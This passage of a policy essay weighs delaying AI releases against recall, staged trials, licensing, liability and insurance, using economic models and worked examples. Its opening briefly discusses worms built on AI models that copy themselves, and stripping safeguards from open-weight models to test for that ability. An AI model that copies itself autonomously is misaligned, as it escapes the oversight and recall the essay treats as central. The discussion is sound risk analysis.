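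Limits on publishing weights are easier to justify. Anyone who wanted to release a worm built on a closed model would first have to steal the weights, and some companies have added safeguards against this, according to *personality self replicators*, a 2026 post on the Alignment Forum. But anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. Before publishing one, developers could therefore remove its safeguards and test whether it can copy itself.

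The two leading American companies have made such tests less important in their safety rules. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic no longer lists autonomous replication among the abilities that trigger its stricter safeguards, and that OpenAI has made it a research topic that can't delay a release. Both companies host their main models and can withdraw them, so a mistake about this ability would have less serious consequences for them than for a developer that publishes its model weights.

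## When delay is worth the lost benefit

Keeping an AI system off the market prevents the good it would have done as well as the harm. If a government delays a household robot by a year, buyers lose a year of help with the housework, even if the robot turns out to be safe. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how likely a serious flaw is, how many robots the maker could recall, and whether anyone would find the flaw during the delay.

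### A break-even point for recall

Suppose a new device would bring its users benefits worth 10 units in its first year. There is a 10% chance that it has a hidden flaw. If it does, the devices that the maker can't recall will cause damage. That damage would total 200 units if the maker could recall none of them. A year of testing would reveal the flaw before anyone bought the device.

Waiting is worth 0 in the first year. The expected value of releasing the device now, meaning the average over both possibilities, is:

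10 − 0.1 × 200 × share of devices that can't be recalled

Release and waiting are equally good if the maker can recall half of the devices, and release is better only if it can recall more than half. After the first year the two choices have the same results, because by then everybody knows whether the device is flawed.

The table puts some real recall rates into this invented example.

| Type of product | Share recalled | Expected first-year value of release |
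|---|---|---|
| Published weights | 0% | −10 |
| American cars, average recall | 62.1% | 2.4 |
| Teslas updated remotely | 98.4% | 9.7 |
| Hosted model | 100% | 10 |

The figures overstate the case for release in one respect, because they leave out any harm the devices do before the recall. Recalls can take years. Tesla agreed to its Autopilot recall 28 months after the investigation began.

The break-even point also depends heavily on the risk. If the chance of a flaw were 5%, release would be at least as good as waiting, even with no recall. At 20%, the maker would need to be able to recall more than three quarters of the devices. If the chance stayed at 10% but the possible damage were 2,000, the maker would need to be able to recall more than 95%. Two people who agree about everything else could still disagree about release because one thinks a flaw is twice as likely.

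Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open until more is known *quasi-option value*. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher worked out the idea in 1974 for environmental decisions. *Metis AI* (2026) explains that ordinary cost-benefit calculations tend to underrate this benefit because they treat decisions as final.

*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a paper on when companies should adopt AI, cautions that waiting has this value only if there is a real decision to make later and a credible right to make it. California's moratorium on chatbot toys meets this condition only in part, because it ends on a fixed date even if nobody has learned anything by then.

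### Why irreversible damage favours going slowly

Two economists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology have applied similar reasoning to a whole economy. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, imagine many sectors that can each switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. They make four assumptions about the danger:

- The new technology may lead to a disaster, meaning that it turns out to have many harmful uses. Nobody knows at first whether it will.
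- A disaster damages every sector that is still using the technology, and the damage is greater if the technology has become more capable.
- Some sectors can't switch back to the old technology when the disaster comes.
- People learn about the danger as time passes, however many sectors have adopted the technology. Each year without a disaster makes one seem less likely.

On these assumptions, a sector should adopt the new technology once:

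extra output now > yearly chance of disaster × chance of being unable to switch back × cost of being stuck

The loss from being stuck with the new technology is all the later damage plus the output the old technology would have produced, minus whatever the new one still produces. If every sector could switch back immediately, there would be no such loss, and each sector should adopt the new technology as soon as it was more productive. In this model, therefore, a technology's danger is a reason to delay only if people might be unable to give it up.

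Acemoglu and Lensman conclude that adoption should be gradual. The sectors with the least potential for damage should adopt first, and the others should follow as years pass without a disaster. Adoption typically starts slowly and speeds up once people are fairly confident that the technology is safe.

In one illustration of this, the chance of disaster is 20%, and the disaster would arrive after 20 years on average. Damage would be between one and five times a sector's output, and half of the sectors using the technology would be unable to switch back. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology grows 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, and almost 60 years if it grows 1.8 points faster.

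A better technology should spread more slowly in sectors where the damage from misuse would exceed what the technology produces. One reason is that a more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it. The other is that when a technology keeps improving quickly, most of its benefits lie far in the future, so a short delay loses only a small part of them. In sectors where the damage would be less than what the technology produces, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

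The 40 and 60 years should not be taken as forecasts. Acemoglu and Lensman got their 20% by doubling a survey estimate of the risk AI poses to human existence, to allow for lesser disasters. They also assume the two technologies start out equal, so delay loses no benefit at first. But their formula shows how much recall matters. If only 5% of sectors were unable to switch back, instead of 50%, full adoption would take about 15 years in the first case and 24 in the second.

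In this model, unregulated companies adopt AI too fast because they bear only part of the damage it causes. Sectors may also adopt it in the wrong order. For example, AI-generated disinformation might be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media companies. A uniform tax can slow adoption, but it can't correct the order in which sectors adopt AI.

Acemoglu and Lensman therefore suggest barring the technology from the sectors where it could do the most social damage until the risk has fallen far enough, and allowing it elsewhere. They prove that in their model some version of this policy is always better than no regulation. A government might, for instance, allow an AI system to run a shop's stock control but not a power grid. The government would need to know roughly which uses are most dangerous, and the EU's AI Act is already an attempt to classify them.

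This policy suits products whose users obey the law. A regulator can stop a power company from using a downloaded model, but it can't stop a criminal from using one.

### When only use reveals the harm

The case for waiting is much weaker if waiting teaches people nothing. Acemoglu and Lensman defend their assumption by arguing that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and contrasts it with learning by doing, in which a harm becomes apparent only when people use the technology.

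Gans's model has two periods. In the first, a planner decides what share of people may adopt AI, from none to all. If AI is harmful, the chance of discovering this by the second period equals the share who have adopted it, so a complete ban would reveal nothing.

The table gives Gans's results for how the prospect of learning should change adoption in the first period. An optimist here expects the benefits to exceed the harm, and a pessimist expects the opposite.

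| How people learn | If adoption is reversible | If adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| By using AI | Adopt faster | Optimists should slow down; pessimists may speed up |
| In a laboratory | No change | Optimists should slow down; pessimists need not change |

A small example shows why even a pessimist might allow a product that can be recalled. Suppose the product yields a benefit of 1 in each period but has a 40% chance of being harmful, in which case it does 3 of damage. The expected result in the first period is 1 − 0.4 × 3, a loss of 0.2. The planner then withdraws the product if it proves harmful, but there is a 60% chance that it proves safe and yields 1 in the next period, for an expected gain of 0.6. Trying the product is therefore better than banning it, unless the planner cares very little about the future.

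Which kind of learning applies depends on the harm. Gans thinks laboratory tests work well where a product behaves much the same after release, as with drugs and building materials. They work less well where the harm depends on how people respond. A test can show that a chatbot will write a student's essay, but not how schools will change their teaching once every student has a chatbot. Nor can it show what years with a companion toy would do to a child.

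Testing an AI before release is a better way to learn whether it can help with biological weapons or hacking than watching how people use it afterward, which would mean waiting for a real attack.

#### How much a trial can teach

Suppose that only use can reveal the flaw in the device from the first example, and that the maker can't recall any devices. The expected first-year value is 10 − 20 = −10 if the maker releases all of them, and 1 − 2 = −1 if it runs a trial with a tenth of them.

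The trial alone is slightly worse than never releasing the device, which is worth 0, but what people learn from it may justify it. If the trial is sure to expose any flaw, the device has a 90% chance of passing. The maker could then sell it to everybody from the second year on, so the expected gain is 9 in each of those years.

A small trial may well miss the flaw, though. On Gans's assumption, a tenth-scale trial would have only a 10% chance of exposing it. A clean result would reduce the estimated chance of a flaw from 10% to 9.1%, and a full release would still have an expected value of about −8 in its first year. The trial would need at least a 53% chance of exposing the flaw for a clean result to make that value positive. Close monitoring and a varied group of users might raise the chance that far without enlarging the trial.

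Gans favours this sort of experiment over a pause. *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, an opinion article from June 2024, argues for more small-scale trials to find harms while people can still limit the damage.

#### A speed limit that moves

A regulator can also spread the release over many steps. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines both kinds of learning in one model and recommends an "adaptive speed limit", a cap on how widely a company may have deployed a technology by a given date. The regulator sets the cap using what people have learned so far. For example, it might let a robot company sell 10,000 machines in the first year and, if nothing alarming happened, 100,000 in the second.

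A proof shows that in this model no rule guarantees society a better result than a speed limit when the regulator doesn't know what the company knows or how much it stands to gain from taking risks. A company that wants to go too fast can't exceed the limit. A company that goes more slowly usually does so because it sees value in being able to stop later, and society gains from its caution too. The speed limit is also the only rule with this guarantee that the regulator would never have a reason to replace halfway through.

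A speed limit can't do much once a model's weights are published, because any number of people can then start using it at once. A developer can host the model first, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3 for eleven days, but that is a short trial. Koh and Sanguanmoo also leave open where the limit should be, who should decide, and how to enforce it.

### What wide distribution is worth

The best-known estimate of the benefits from open-weight models is $24.8 billion for 2025. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, based it on prices and usage at OpenRouter, the service that passes requests to many models. They calculated it in four steps:

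1. For each week from June to August 2025, they looked at every closed model in use and searched for an open model that scored higher on a benchmark and cost less.
2. Where they found one, they worked out what the closed model's users would have saved by switching.
3. They repeated this with four benchmarks and three ways of choosing the replacement. The savings ranged from 57% to 80% of all spending on OpenRouter, with a median of 70.6%.
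4. They applied the median to an estimate of $35.1 billion for the whole market in which businesses and developers buy access to language models.

The $24.8 billion is money that users could have saved but didn't. Nagle and Yue also estimated what open models were already worth to their users, based on what those users would have paid for the cheapest closed model that was at least as good. They put this value at between $350 million and $1.23 billion a year, so a ban on open models in 2025 would have cost existing users at most about a twentieth of the $24.8 billion.

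Even the potential savings are uncertain. OpenRouter handled about 1% of the market or less, and its customers may not be typical. Nagle and Yue can't say why so many people paid more for a model that scored lower. If customers hadn't heard of the alternatives, they could have saved money without giving anything up, but if they were paying for reliability, safety or a company they could hold liable, switching would have lost them something the benchmarks don't measure. Some could also have saved money by moving to a newer closed model.

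The estimate leaves out other benefits, including models that people adapt for their own purposes and research that builds on open models. These could be worth more than the savings.

Every open model in the OpenRouter data ran on somebody's servers, which is the most important detail for decisions about recall. The prices were low largely because many hosts competed to offer the same model. DeepSeek-V3, for instance, had 16. A developer could get some of that competition by licensing its weights to several vetted companies without publishing them. It would probably charge those companies a fee, and a thief would have more places to steal the weights from, but the developer could still have the model withdrawn.

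Use of open models has grown quickly since then. Their share of the text processed on OpenRouter averaged about 20% in the summer of 2025 and was nearly a third by late that year (Business Standard, 2026). By June 2026 it was 69%, according to the investor Tomasz Tunguz, who left out models that the data didn't name. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume cost per token falls* reports that on another service, open models processed 36% of the text in July 2026 but received about 9% of the spending. So users have probably captured some of the savings that Nagle and Yue described, and a ban would cost more now than in 2025.

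Open models may also save money for people who never use them. Mozilla, which campaigns for open-source software, found that the price of GPT-4-level performance fell from about $20 per million tokens to $0.40 in three years. It attributes much of the fall to competition from open models. Better chips and more efficient models must also have contributed, and Mozilla's figures don't show how much of the fall came from each cause.

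There seems to be no similar estimate for AI that runs on people's own devices. Its privacy and offline use might matter most in poorer countries, where connections are often slow or expensive, though many people there can't afford a device that runs a good model. *Beyond the Binary* acknowledges that studies of the economic impact of open-weight models are limited. It instead uses a forecast that open-source software will add about 2.2% to national economies in the long run, which is little help in estimating the value of a language model on a phone.

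### What each tool costs

Delaying a safe product sacrifices more of its benefits than any other way of limiting risk, because nobody can use it during the delay, while the alternatives let at least some people use it.

| Tool | Cost if the product is safe | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | All the benefits during the delay | Pointless if nobody learns anything |
| Staged release | Some of the early benefits | A small trial may miss the flaw |
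| Licensing | Testing, paperwork and a wait for approval | Officials may not know what to test for |
| Liability | Some useful products never appear | A company can't pay more than it owns |
| Insurance | Premiums | Insurers have little past data on AI disasters |
| Duty to keep devices recallable | Years of updates and security work | Somebody could misuse the connection |

#### Licensing by private regulators

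A licence can sacrifice much less benefit than a ban if officials decide quickly. Gans discusses a proposal by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark in which the government would set the required result, such as a low accident rate for self-driving cars. Companies would have to hire one of several licensed private regulators to see that they achieved it. Competition might make these regulators faster than a government agency, but it might make them lenient too, since the companies they supervise would be paying them.

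#### Liability and insurance

Liability makes companies pay for the harm they cause and leaves the decision about release to them. Suppose the maker of the device in the first example received the full benefit of 10 and had to pay for all the damage. If it couldn't recall any devices, it would expect to pay 20, so it would choose to wait even without a government order.

Liability works only if the company can pay for the harm. If it had assets worth 50, it could lose no more than that, so it would expect to pay 0.1 × 50 = 5. Release would then look profitable even though the expected loss to society was 10. Liability is therefore better suited to toys that give bad advice than to a model that could help start a pandemic. It is also hard to apply to published weights, because a stranger may have removed the safeguards before the harm occurred.

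The threat of liability can discourage useful products too. Gans cites a study in which patenting of medical implants fell by 35% after it emerged that product liability might be extended. The figure doesn't show how many of the missing implants would have been safe.

Requiring companies to buy insurance would help when they can't pay for the damage they cause. It would also reward them for making their products easier to recall. If the premium equalled the expected damage, the maker in the example would pay 20 with no recall, 7.6 with the average American recall rate for cars, and 0.3 with Tesla's rate. But insurers would find it hard to set such a premium for a new kind of AI. They also prefer risks that affect a few customers at a time, and a flaw in a popular model would affect all its users at once.

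Acemoglu and Lensman propose taxing each sector's use of the technology, so that the sector pays for the expected damage its companies would otherwise ignore. The tax is proportional to the chance that the sector can't switch back.

#### A duty to keep devices recallable

In the first example, raising the recall rate from 62.1% to 98.4% adds about 7.3 to the expected value of release. A duty to keep devices recallable would therefore be worthwhile even if it removed most of the benefits of owning one. However, a 1% chance that a hacker would use the recall connection to do damage worth 200 would reduce that gain by 2.

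No developer could meet a duty to be able to recall a model once its weights are published, but the host of a model already meets it. Even the suspension of Fable 5 in June 2026 probably sacrificed less benefit than delaying every model before release would.

Recall is also less disruptive if people have something else to use. Gans recommends public funding for a wider range of AI designs, because by the time a harm appears, the leading design may be so far ahead that nobody can easily switch to a safer one. This funding would also reduce the dependence on a single design that makes governments hesitate to order a recall.

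### The estimates that are missing

Nobody has a reliable figure for the chance that a particular AI product has a disastrous flaw, yet a modest change in that chance can reverse the decision, as it does in the first example. A regulator could instead work out how high the risk would have to be for waiting to be better, and then ask whether testers could rule out a risk that high.

Recall rates are easier to measure. The United States has good figures for cars, but household robots are too new to have much recall data. A government could require makers to run a drill in which they send a harmless update to every device and report how many installed it within a week. The drill would also give a rough idea of what it costs to keep devices recallable.

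Researchers also lack figures on the value of local AI. They could ask people how much they would have to be paid to give up a local model for a month, or compare clinics that use a local model with clinics that depend on an internet connection. Without such figures, governments may underestimate what people would lose from limits on home hardware.

The least studied question may be how much people learn from a year of waiting compared with a year of use. Acemoglu and Lensman assume a rate of learning, and Gans doesn't try to rank the two ways of learning. Companies and regulators could collect evidence by recording whether a test before release could have caught each serious fault they find afterward. If tests could have caught most of these faults, the case for delaying irreversible releases would be much stronger.
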